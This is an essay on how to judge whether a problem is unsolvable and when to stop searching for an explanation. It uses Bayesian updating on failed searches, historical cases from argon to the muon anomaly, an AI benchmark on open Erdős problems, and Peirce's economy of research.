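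That doesn't follow from one bad example. Hilbert had a better case in mathematics, where he had made a similar claim in 1900, because there he counted a proof that a task is impossible as a solution. But the day before the Königsberg speech, in the same city, Kurt Gödel had announced the first version of his incompleteness theorem. According to the theorem, any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic, if a computer could list them, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of elementary logic, whether it is valid. These results show that no single such set of axioms and no single procedure will settle every case, but neither identifies a question that nobody could ever answer, since stronger axioms or a new idea may settle any particular case.

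### What the look of a problem is worth as evidence

The best-known recent argument against conceding early comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" (2007) discusses vitalism, the theory that living things depend on a special force. Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, had called the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky replies that a phenomenon seems mysterious because of the observer's ignorance, just as a blank patch on a map reflects what the mapmaker didn't know. In "On Doing the Impossible" (2008), he advises against giving up on a problem just because it seems impossible, since people often call a problem impossible when they can't see how to start.

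This is a good objection to claim (a), because an observer's feeling of mystery is very weak evidence that the phenomenon has no explanation. It works less well against claim (b), that the explanation is beyond human beings, because (b) is already about the people looking for the explanation.

We can put the rest of the argument in terms of probability. Call a problem unsolvable if claim (a) or claim (b) is true of it. If a problem looks unsolvable, then

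odds that it is unsolvable = odds before we looked × (share of unsolvable problems that look unsolvable ÷ share of solvable problems that look unsolvable).

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose one hard problem in five is unsolvable, which gives prior odds of 1 to 4, and 95% of unsolvable problems look unsolvable. If only 5% of solvable problems look that way, the ratio is 19, the odds rise to 19 to 4, and the probability that the problem is unsolvable is about 83%. But if half of all solvable problems look unsolvable at first, the ratio is only 1.9 and the probability is about 32%, so looking unsolvable is weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable.

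For problems that nobody has seriously studied, the ratio is probably low. We judge a problem by the methods we can think of, so a problem whose method is undiscovered looks much the same to us as one for which no method exists.

Unsolvable problems also don't always look unsolvable. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found formulas for equations of the third and fourth degree, and for more than two hundred years a similar formula for the fifth degree, which turned out to be impossible, looked like the next step. Inventors likewise thought they could build perpetual motion machines. If half of unsolvable problems look unsolvable, and half of solvable ones do too, the likelihood ratio is 1, and how a problem looks is no evidence of whether it can be solved.

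We can't estimate these shares from stories like those of Comte and Bohr. People remember Comte's sentence because Kirchhoff refuted it. If someone in 1835 said that nobody would ever know what songs the first human beings sang, he has been right so far, and no one quotes him. Refuted pronouncements show that such pronouncements can be wrong, but not how often they are. Selection can also make concessions look more reliable than they are. If a concession persuades everyone, nobody works on the problem, and the person who conceded seems to have been right.

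A list drawn up in advance would be better evidence, and du Bois-Reymond supplied a short one in an 1880 speech, where he named seven riddles of the world. He thought three of them unsolvable: the nature of matter and force, the origin of motion, and the origin of simple sensations. He expected science to be able to explain the origin of life, the apparent purpose in nature, and the origin of rational thought and language. He was unsure about free will. Evolutionary theory now explains much of the apparent purpose in nature, and researchers have partial accounts of how life and language began. None of the three riddles he thought unsolvable has an agreed solution. This is a much better record than Comte's, but it is one man's list of seven, and some of the riddles are philosophical questions of a kind that rarely gets an agreed answer.

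### Limits of the human mind

Some philosophers defend claim (b) by arguing from what minds are, not from how any problem looks. In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which we can at least approach with methods we roughly understand, from mysteries, which remain as obscure to us as when people first asked about them. He regards the mind as a biological organ. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires it to turn according to the prime numbers, because it lacks the concept. If human beings have an inborn capacity for forming theories, that capacity also has a structure, which lets us reach good theories quickly in some fields and probably puts the right theories out of reach in others.

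The philosopher Colin McGinn applied this to consciousness in "Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?" (1989). He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He accepts that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, so he rejects claim (a). But he argues that human minds are closed to this property, although another kind of mind might understand it easily. Introspection acquaints us with our own experience but not with the brain, and the senses show us the brain only as an object in space. If we infer hidden properties from what we perceive, he argues, we will arrive only at more spatial properties.

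The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who spent much of his career arguing that science can explain consciousness, replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that the comparison with animals is misleading. A monkey that can't understand the answer to a physics question can't understand the question either, so it isn't puzzled. Humans can ask about consciousness, and our language lets us state and consider an unlimited range of possible answers. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he added that human understanding isn't limited to what one person can grasp, because people share it across teams and extend it with writing, diagrams and instruments.

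Dennett shows that we can't infer our own limits from those of rats and monkeys, but he doesn't show that we can understand the answer to every question we can ask. For example, a child can ask whether White can always win at chess, but the complete proof might contain more positions than all the people on Earth could read, and there may be no shorter proof.

McGinn's argument is weakest at the step about inference. Physicists have inferred quantum states from instrument readings, even though a quantum state resembles nothing anyone has perceived. If they could form that concept, it is hard to be sure that no one could form the one McGinn has in mind. Chomsky's more general claim seems plausible, because a finite brain with a particular history is unlikely to be able to understand everything. But we can't use his claim to tell which questions are the mysteries, so a chemist who is stuck can't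 cite it as evidence that her own problem is one of them.

### What a proof of impossibility rules out

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a task is impossible. One of the oldest such tasks is squaring the circle, which means drawing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a straightedge and compass in a finite number of steps. If the circle has radius 1, its area is π, so the side of the square must be √π.

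A straightedge gives lines and a compass gives circles, and the points where these cross are solutions of linear and quadratic equations. Starting from a length of 1, we can therefore draw only lengths that we can calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is the solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. For example, √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π solves no equation of this kind, so we can't draw π. We can't draw √π either, because if we could, we could also draw its square, π.

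The proof rules out every construction with these tools, including those nobody has thought of, but it does not rule out solutions with other tools. A wheel of radius 1 rolls forward by exactly π in half a turn, and from that length one can construct √π with straightedge and compass. The Greeks had exact solutions that used special curves, such as the spiral of Archimedes. The proof also does not rule out approximations. The fraction 355/113 is easy to construct and differs from π by less than one part in ten million.

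The theorem about equations of the fifth degree is also narrower than it may sound. Schoolchildren learn a formula that gives the solutions of a quadratic equation in terms of its coefficients. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824, after an incomplete proof by Paolo Ruffini, that no formula using only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots of any order does the same for the general equation of the fifth degree (the quintic).

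A later version of the proof, which goes back to Évariste Galois, shows where the difficulty lies. Rearranging the solutions of an equation doesn't change its coefficients. A formula built from the coefficients must distinguish the solutions, and it can do this only by taking roots. Each root can reduce the set of rearrangements only in certain ways. With four solutions, there are 24 rearrangements, and suitable roots reduce them to 12, then 4, 2 and finally 1. With five solutions, there are 120. The first root can reduce these to 60, but no further root can reduce them any more.

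Despite the theorem, every quintic equation has at least one solution, and a computer can calculate it to as many digits as anyone wants. The equation x⁵ − x − 1 = 0 has the solution 1.1673…, though no formula of the permitted kind expresses it. Some quintics, such as x⁵ = 2, do have such formulas. In 1858 Charles Hermite solved the general quintic by also allowing elliptic modular functions.

Both claims of impossibility specify which tools are allowed. Lindemann's proof rules out squaring the circle with compass and straightedge, so a geometer who does it with a spiral has solved a different problem. Comte wrote that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars "by any means", which no one could know without listing all the means that science will ever have, and an astronomer with a prism can refute him. A scientist who wants to give up because of a proof therefore has to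 show that its assumptions describe the real situation and that she needs what it rules out. An engineer who needs π to six decimal places, for example, has no reason to give up because of Lindemann. The same conditions apply to theorems about how hard it is to explain large neural networks, which depend on a definition of explanation.

People can also reasonably stop before there is a proof. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle, 107 years before Lindemann showed that they were bound to fail. It acted on claim (d), that looking further is not worthwhile, partly out of concern for people who neglected their families and businesses to work on the problem. Its members had examined many attempts and found a mistake in every one, so they had more evidence than just that the problem looked unsolvable.

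## What does a long, failed search for an explanation show?

Failed attempts, such as the attempts to square the circle sent to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, are usually better evidence that there is nothing to find than how the problem looks. How much better depends on how likely the attempts were to succeed if there had been something to find.

### How much each failure counts

Let p be the probability, before the search, that there is an explanation people could find. Let q be the detection chance, which is the probability that one attempt would find the explanation if there is one. If there is an explanation, an attempt fails with probability 1 − q. If there is none, it is certain to fail. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't make the next more likely to fail. If there is an explanation, n attempts then all fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.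 By Bayes' rule, the probability that there is an explanation after n failures is

p(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)].

The numerator is the probability that an explanation exists and everyone missed it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that no explanation exists.

Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.1. After 10 failures, (1 − q)ⁿ is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the probability that an explanation exists falls from 0.50 to about 0.26. After 20 failures, that probability is about 0.11.

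Each failed attempt multiplies the odds that there is an explanation by 1 − q, where q is the chance that the attempt would have found the explanation if there were one. One failure with a q of 90% therefore lowers the odds as much as about 22 failures with a q of 10%, and failures with a q of zero don't lower them at all. Years, money and published papers are poor measures of how much a failed search has shown, because they don't measure how likely the search was to find an explanation if there were one.

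Researchers seldom know the detection chance, and they can easily overestimate it. If it is 1% rather than 10%, ten failures lower the probability only from 50% to 47%. The starting probability also matters. A pharmacologist who is 99% sure that paracetamol relieves pain through some mechanism people could find should still be 92% sure after 20 failures, each with a detection chance of 10%.

### Attempts that fail together

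Attempts are rarely independent. Researchers in one field learn from the same textbooks, buy the same instruments and make the same assumptions, so whatever defeats one of them may defeat them all. Suppose that, if there is an explanation, there is a probability of one half that the whole toolkit is blind to it. Otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it, as before. The probability that n attempts all fail even though there is an explanation is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which never drops below one half. With p at 0.5, the probability of an explanation can therefore never fall below

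0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 1/3.

A second toolkit lowers this limit. If it has an independent 1/2 chance of being blind, both toolkits are blind with probability 1/4, and the limit is 1/5. The table compares the three situations. In the last column, researchers divide their attempts equally between the two toolkits.

| Failed attempts | Independent attempts | One toolkit that may be blind | Two such toolkits |
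|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

With one toolkit, the last 80 failures in the table hardly matter. Repeating a method mostly tells us whether that method works.

Before the search, the probability was 0.50 that people could find no explanation, 0.25 that they could find one but only with a different toolkit, and 0.25 that they could find one with this toolkit. After 20 failures with this toolkit, these probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The first is still twice the second because the search was certain to fail in either case. So a long, failed search with one set of methods is good evidence that these methods won't find an explanation, but it doesn't help us decide whether the methods are at fault (claim (c)) or the explanation is missing or beyond human reach (claims (a) and (b)).

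### A search at sea

Search planners have worked with this problem for decades. Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, and two years of searching failed to find the wreck. French investigators then asked a group of analysts where to look next. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts used the failed searches. They represented the possible locations by 75,000 weighted points within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one.

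The analysts also allowed for search attempts that fail together. Aircraft and ships had looked for floating debris for almost six days before they found any. Such a long delay seemed so unlikely that the analysts assumed a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for unknown reasons. Ships had also listened for the beacons on the two flight recorders. The analysts gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons survived or broke independently of each other, the chance of hearing at least one was 92%. If they survived or broke together, the chance was 90% × 80% = 72%, the same as for a single beacon. The analysts used a weighted average of the two figures, 77%.

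In April 2011, after a week of searching, a team found the wreck in an area that the listening ships had thoroughly covered. Investigators tested one of the beacons with a fully charged battery and got no signal. Welsh remarks in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled the area out. Stone agrees in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that the ships had covered the location and would very likely have heard working beacons.

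The searchers knew there was a wreck, so each failed search only shifted probability from one place to another. Many unexplained observations in science are similar. If a spacecraft slows down more than predicted, almost everyone expects there to be a cause, and ruling out one makes the others more likely, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### Nitrogen and antenna noise

We can compare this with some residues that scientists did pursue. They differ in how long the search took and in what it found.

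| Residue | Reported | Answered | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen from air is too heavy | 1892 | 1894 | New object (a gas) |
| An antenna picks up too much noise | 1965 | 1965 | New object (radiation from the early universe) |
| Uranus leaves its predicted path | 1821 | 1846 | New object (a planet) |
| Mercury's orbit turns too fast | 1859 | 1915 | New theory |
| The Pioneer spacecraft slow down too much | 1998 | 2012 | Artefact |
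| The muon is too magnetic | 2001 | 2025, provisionally | Corrected calculation |

In 1892 the physicist Lord Rayleigh was measuring the densities of gases. He obtained nitrogen in two ways, by removing the other known gases from air and by making it from compounds such as ammonia. In his later measurements, a glass globe held 2.3102 grams of the nitrogen from air but 2.2990 grams of the nitrogen from compounds. The difference was about 0.5%, much larger than the variation among his three methods of preparing nitrogen from air, which agreed to within 0.0003 grams.

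Rayleigh suspected impurities first. Leftover oxygen would have made the nitrogen from air heavier, but oxygen is only about one seventh denser than nitrogen, so he would have needed more than 3% of it, which he could hardly have missed. Leftover hydrogen would have made the chemical nitrogen lighter. He tested this by adding hydrogen to nitrogen from air, and his purification removed it. Next he considered whether some of the molecules in the chemical nitrogen had split into single atoms. But electric discharges did not remove the difference in density, and the density of a sample he kept for eight months did not change.

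The remaining possibility was that the air contained a heavier gas. Rayleigh and the chemist William Ramsay removed the nitrogen, Rayleigh with electric sparks and Ramsay with hot magnesium. Each had a small amount of gas left that would not react with anything, and its spectrum matched no known element. They announced it in August 1894 and named it argon. It makes up about 1.2% of what Rayleigh had taken for pure nitrogen and is about 43% denser than nitrogen, which accounts for the 0.5% difference in density.

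A search that finds nothing may only mean that the method doesn't work, so a failure is stronger evidence when researchers have tested the method. Rayleigh added hydrogen, the impurity he was looking for, and showed that his purification would have removed it. The sonar operators in the Atlantic had a similar check, because they could see objects as small as oil drums on the sea floor.

Henry Cavendish had done the experiment with sparks in 1785. He reported a small bubble of gas that he could not get rid of, at most 1/120 of the nitrogen he had started with. We now know it was mostly argon. It went unexplained for a century, but this was not a failed search, because chemists did not investigate it during that time.

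Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories, had a larger unexplained residue in 1964. Radio engineers express noise as a temperature. With their antenna pointing straight up, Penzias and Wilson measured 6.7 degrees above absolute zero. The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 degrees, and the antenna and the ground for 0.9. The remaining 3.5 degrees, with an uncertainty of 1 degree, came from every part of the sky and did not change with the seasons.

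They first looked for a source in their surroundings. Pointing the antenna at New York made no difference, so the noise wasn't coming from the city. They ruled out the Milky Way because its signal would have been stronger in some directions than in others, and a 1962 high-altitude nuclear test because its radiation would have faded over the months. Then they taped over the antenna's joints, removed two pigeons nesting in it and cleaned out the droppings, but most of the noise remained.

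All of these attempts assumed that the noise came from the equipment, its surroundings or a known source in the sky. Further cleaning could not have revealed the source. Penzias learned of it when he mentioned the problem on the telephone to another astronomer, Bernard Burke, who had heard of work by Robert Dicke's group at Princeton. The group expected the hot early universe to have left faint radiation everywhere and was building a receiver to look for it. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted such radiation in 1948, at about 5 degrees above absolute zero. Penzias and Wilson had investigated the noise carefully without knowing that an explanation had been in print for 16 years.

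Their failed attempts were still useful. They had ruled out the city, the galaxy and the pigeons, so they had good reason to accept the new explanation as soon as they heard it.

### Uranus and Mercury

When Alexis Bouvard published tables of the motion of Uranus in 1821, he could not fit one orbit to all the observations. He blamed the older ones, which astronomers had made before they knew that Uranus was a planet, and left them out. But Uranus soon departed from the new tables too, which errors in the old observations could not explain. By the mid-1840s the planet was nearly two arcminutes from its predicted place, about one fifteenth of the width of the full moon.

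Astronomers also considered a thin substance in space that slowed Uranus, an unseen moon, a collision with a comet, and a failure of Newton's law of gravity at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle searched the region Le Verrier had given him from Berlin and found Neptune the same night, within one degree of the predicted position.

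The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century, but in 1859 Le Verrier reported 38 more, which Simon Newcomb later corrected to 43. If Venus were about a tenth heavier than astronomers thought, its pull would have explained the excess, but it would also have disturbed the Earth's motion more than anyone observed. Le Verrier therefore proposed a planet, or a group of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit.

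A country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a dark spot cross the sun. Le Verrier visited him and believed him, and astronomers called the planet Vulcan. They searched for it for about fifty years, mainly during solar eclipses, when they could see objects close to the sun. Two observers reported seeing it during the 1878 eclipse, but nobody could confirm what they saw. By 1908 astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California had photographed the region at several eclipses without finding any body large enough to explain Mercury's motion. Others had proposed dust near the sun, or a law of gravity in which the force falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. The moon's motion later ruled out the modified law. In November 1915 Albert Einstein calculated an extra 43 arcseconds per century from his new theory of gravity, without adjusting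 any number to fit Mercury.

Le Verrier used the same reasoning for Uranus, where it succeeded, and for Mercury, where he had no way to tell in 1859 that it would fail. The eclipse photographs had a high chance of showing a planet if there was one, so they were strong evidence against Vulcan, but they could not have detected general relativity. After half a century of failure, astronomers had good grounds for giving up the planet but not for thinking that the 43 arcseconds had no explanation.

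### The Pioneer spacecraft

Pioneer 10 and 11, which NASA launched in 1972 and 1973, were the first spacecraft to visit Jupiter and then head out of the solar system. Their radio signals indicated a small extra acceleration towards the sun. Anderson, Lau and colleagues put it at (8.74 ± 1.33) × 10⁻⁸ cm/s² in *Search for a Standard Explanation of the Pioneer Anomaly*, about ten billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. Some physicists hoped for a new law of gravity, but Anderson and colleagues insisted on first checking for causes on board the spacecraft.

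One such cause was heat. Thermal radiation carries momentum, so a spacecraft that gives off more of it on one side recoils towards the other. An imbalance of about 65 watts would be enough for a craft of about 250 kilograms, and the plutonium generators produced roughly 2,500 watts of heat at launch. But Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data did not support any of the thermal models proposed by then.

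The early analyses had described the acceleration as constant, whereas a force from heat should weaken as the plutonium decays. *A Route to Understanding of the Pioneer Anomaly* explains how to test for this weakening. The plutonium has a half-life of 87.74 years, so it would have lost only about 9% of its power over the 11.5 years of data used up to then. That small a change would be hard to detect in such a faint effect. Over 30 years, a period for which useful data existed, the loss would be about 21%. So the early analyses had tested for heat, but with a fairly low chance of detecting it.

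*Thermal Analysis of the Pioneer Anomaly* (2008) argued that the evidence did not rule out heat as an explanation. In *Support for the thermal origin of the Pioneer anomaly*, Turyshev, Toth and colleagues (2012) built a detailed computer model of the two spacecraft from the original design documents and the temperature and power readings that the craft had sent back. They used the model to estimate the recoil force from the heat the craft gave off, then estimated that force separately from the radio signals alone. The two estimates did not differ significantly, and once they included the recoil, no unexplained acceleration remained. Slava Turyshev had also co-authored the paper that found no support for heat.

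Not everyone accepts this. *On the possible onset of the Pioneer anomaly* (2015) takes a weighted mean of two thermal models, attributes only about 12% of the acceleration to heat, and says the anomaly will remain a mystery until a new mission measures it. But if two models disagree strongly, at least one of them is wrong, and averaging them does not correct the error. Turyshev and colleagues have the better case because they found the same force by two different methods.

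### The muon

The muon is a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron. It behaves like a small magnet whose strength physicists express by a number g, which is slightly more than 2. They study half the excess over 2, a = (g − 2)/2, because every known particle and force contributes to it, and undiscovered particles would too. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the measured value of a is now 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5. In 2020 the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative used the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, to predict 116,591,810 ± 43, about 260 below the measured value.

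Physicists first ruled out a faulty measurement. An experiment at Brookhaven in New York State had found the excess in 2001, and an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago confirmed it with results in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The theoretical contributions from electromagnetism and the weak force were known too precisely to contain an error this large. The remaining explanations were new particles or a mistake in the calculated contribution of the strong force, which binds quarks together.

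Theorists had estimated the main part of that contribution from measurements of how often colliding electrons and positrons produce particles made of quarks. Several groups got similar results, but they used largely the same measurements, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. In 2021 the BMW collaboration instead calculated the contribution directly from the theory, using a computer simulation that represents space and time as a grid, or lattice. *Run 2/3 measurement of the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (2025) reports that this result was closer to the experimental value and differed from the older method's result by 2.1 standard deviations.

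The measurements behind the older method then came into conflict. CMD-3, an experiment at a Russian collider, remeasured the most important type of collision and disagreed with earlier experiments. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of experts questioned the CMD-3 team at length and found no error. But nobody has found a scientific reason to discard any of the other measurements either, and they conflict too much to average. Aliberti and colleagues therefore based the Theory Initiative's new prediction on lattice calculations. *Precision Muon Physics* (2026) compares the 2020 value for the disputed contribution, 6,931 ± 40, with the 2025 value, 7,132 ± 61. With the higher value, the gap between experiment and theory shrinks to 38 ± 63, which is consistent with zero.

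Later work has supported the correction. In April 2026 an international team published a calculation that combines the lattice with selected collision data and agrees with experiment to within half a standard deviation, according to a press release from the Jülich research centre, *Verhalten im Einklang mit Standardmodell* (2026). But the new prediction is still several times less precise than the measurement, so an undiscovered particle that added 50 units would go unnoticed. Nobody has yet explained why the collision data disagree with the lattice. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), from the Fermilab experiment, calls for physicists to resolve this before they treat the comparison with theory as firm. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) likewise reports that the muon puzzle seems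 to be over but that there is a new clash with other experiments. The unexplained discrepancy now lies in the collision data rather than the muon, and it may turn out to be an artefact.

### What the solved cases leave out

These six cases are famous because people found answers, or at least likely ones, so they don't show that patience is usually rewarded. Textbooks less often include cases like the "Wow! signal", a strong burst of radio waves that a telescope in Ohio picked up in 1977. Astronomers have looked for it again many times without success and still have no agreed explanation. Many smaller unexplained results are never published, because the researcher blames the equipment and moves on.

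Chance is another common answer, though it isn't the answer in any of the six cases. In December 2015, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reported a few more pairs of photons than expected at one energy. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain them. By August 2016, the experiments had collected much more data, and the excess was gone.

People also choose which residues to pursue. Rayleigh's discrepancy was far larger than his measurement error, and he could reproduce it at will. Edward Ohm, an engineer who used the New Jersey antenna before Penzias and Wilson, had also measured an excess of about 3 degrees, but it was within his margin of error, so he had little reason to pursue it. Residues that attract long searches are more likely than others to have an explanation, so what we learn from them may not apply to the rest.

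So we can't use these cases to set a value for p, but they do show how failed attempts can leave the right answer untested. The antenna was clean and the noise came from elsewhere, the eclipse photographs could reveal only planets, and several groups of theorists relied on the same collision data.

### An AI system on 68 open problems

To estimate how often searches succeed, we would need a list of problems fixed in advance and a report on every attempt. Artificial intelligence has recently brought mathematics closer to this. Until 2026, the evidence on whether AI systems can solve open problems came mostly from announcements, and the mathematician Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". In January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* (2026) reported on a database that also records failures and shows a success rate of 1 or 2%, mostly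 on easier problems. Even a large collection of results can lack a full report of failures. In October, OpenAI announced solutions to at least 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given its system, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose which problems the system had failed to solve.

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to do better with a test drawn from the many hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). In August 2026 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues these questions, picked 68 that were still open and that he considered important and difficult. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.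 Each system gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

In the first run, GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four systems solved none. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of infinite network exists, and one of Astra's two answers showed that it does not.

In this test, a failure is very weak evidence about whether a proof or disproof exists. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) mention in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a statement could in principle be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case it has neither, though they do not suggest that this is common. A system may also fail because it has the right argument but cannot write it in Lean, where the proof can be far longer. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of code.

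Epoch AI also ran Astra again on most of the problems, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. This gives a rare direct look at detection chances:

| Problem | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 other problems | 0 of 172 |

About 7% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt on every problem had had an independent 7% chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts on problem 74 would have been less than one in a million. Some problems clearly suited Astra better than others, so its attempts on any one problem tended to succeed or fail together. Some of the successful attempts also repeated the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same and that the six disproofs of problem 74 contained only three distinct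 arguments.

The 172 failures are also weaker evidence than the total suggests, because Astra made only about three attempts per problem. On problem 548, it seems to have had a one in three chance of success per attempt. If it had the same chance on one of the 56 problems, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

Other attempts soon succeeded on some of these problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's results page, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release, which came from a different model. Astra had already solved five of the 17. The other 12 were among the 63 problems on which all of its attempts had failed, so at least five of them must have been among the 56 it had failed on repeatedly.

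## When should one stop looking even though an explanation may exist?

After 20 failed attempts, each with a 10% chance of finding an explanation if there was one, there was still an 11% chance that an explanation existed. Whether to make a 21st attempt also depends on how much effort it would take and how valuable the answer would be. These considerations bear on claim (d), that looking further is not worth the effort.

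### The economy of research

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who spent some thirty years as a scientist at the US Coast Survey, thought of research as spending from a limited budget. In *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, Wible (1994) treats Peirce's "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research" (1879) as an economic model for choosing between research projects. He thinks it could be called the first piece of modern scientific research in economics.

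Peirce gave the main idea without mathematics in a passage reprinted as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004). As we learn more about a subject, each further piece of knowledge adds less value and takes more resources to get. Beyond some point it isn't worth going on, and some subjects aren't worth starting. Someone with several studies in mind should start with the one that gives the best return on resources and continue until its return is no better than what another study would give at the start. When to leave a question therefore depends partly on what else there is to study. Peirce also limited the claim to a "given state of science", so a cheaper instrument can make an abandoned question worth reopening.

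In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, he discusses an example from a comic account of a survey in San Francisco. The surveyor needed the sum of two distances. He measured one with extreme precision, at great expense, and relied on a driver's guess for the other. While the guess was so uncertain, more precision in the first distance was worth almost nothing.

Peirce thought a hypothesis's low likelihood counted against testing it only because it made the test a poor use of time. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he imagined a man who claims to turn lead into gold, and answered him, "I haven't time to make gold." In 1901, in a text excerpted as *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013), he noted that several able people can spend their working lives disproving one hypothesis, and that in physics the number of possible hypotheses is sometimes infinite. He concluded that we should often give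 up looking for the truth unless we can trust ourselves to guess it before trying very many hypotheses.

### Working on an idea without believing it

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. He thought a scientist could reasonably accept an established theory while working on a newer rival that was solving problems faster. *Rationally warranted promise* refines this distinction and judges in economic terms whether a theory is worth pursuing. Its opening example is physics beyond the Standard Model, where physicists work on many theories without conclusive evidence for any of them.

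The distinction also affects what counts as a good reason. Rune Nyrup argues in his doctoral thesis that if a hypothesis would explain a lot, this is mainly a reason to work on it rather than to accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting a theory means believing it to be at least approximately true (Lichtenstein, 2021, *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*).

A researcher can therefore keep looking for an explanation she thinks probably doesn't exist, if it would be valuable enough, and can stop looking for one she is sure exists.

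Stopping can also create problems. Mapping Ignorance's *The Grand Bazaar of Wisdom (2)* (2013) describes how the philosopher Gerard Radnitzky applied cost-benefit analysis to the decision to stop testing a theory or an observation. A scientist who rejects an observation may need a new account of how her instruments work, and that account may not explain everything the old one did. Penzias and Wilson could have blamed their antenna for the extra noise, but then they would have had less reason to trust their other measurements with it.

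### A stopping rule

We can turn this into a rule. Let p be the current probability that there is an explanation people could find, q the detection chance of the next attempt, V the value of the explanation and c the cost of one attempt. Continue as long as

p × q × V > c.

The left side is the average gain from one more attempt. Each failure lowers p according to the update formula from the last section, and eventually another attempt is no longer worth the resources it would take.

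Suppose p starts at 0.5, q is 0.1 and V is 100 times c. The next attempt is then worth making as long as p is above 0.1. After 20 failures p is 0.108, so we try once more. After the 21st it is 0.099, so we stop, even though there is still about a one in ten chance that an explanation exists.

The table shows what happens if we change one input and leave the others as they were.

| Change | Stop after |
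|---|---|
| None | 21 failures |
| Value is 50 times the cost | 14 failures |
| Value is 1,000 times the cost | 44 failures |
| Starting probability is 0.2 | 8 failures |
| Starting probability is 0.9 | 42 failures |
| Detection chance is 0.5 | 6 failures |
| Detection chance is 0.05 | 28 failures |
| Detection chance is 0.01 | Do not start |

Making the answer ten times as valuable only about doubles the number of attempts, because p falls quickly. A higher detection chance makes each attempt worth more, but we also learn more from each failure, so we stop sooner. With a worse method, we need more failures to become convinced, but once the detection chance falls to 2% in this example, even the first attempt isn't worth making.

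The rule does not include money already spent. Someone who has paid for 21 attempts has no more reason to pay for a 22nd than a newcomer with the same evidence.

### When the inputs are guesses

Small errors in the inputs do little harm. In the original example, planning to stop after 21 failures gives a 45% chance of finding the explanation and an average profit of about 30 times the cost of one attempt. Planning to stop after 15 or 30 failures instead still gives an average profit of about 28 times that cost. But if the detection chance is really 1%, the 21-attempt plan loses about 10 times that cost on average.

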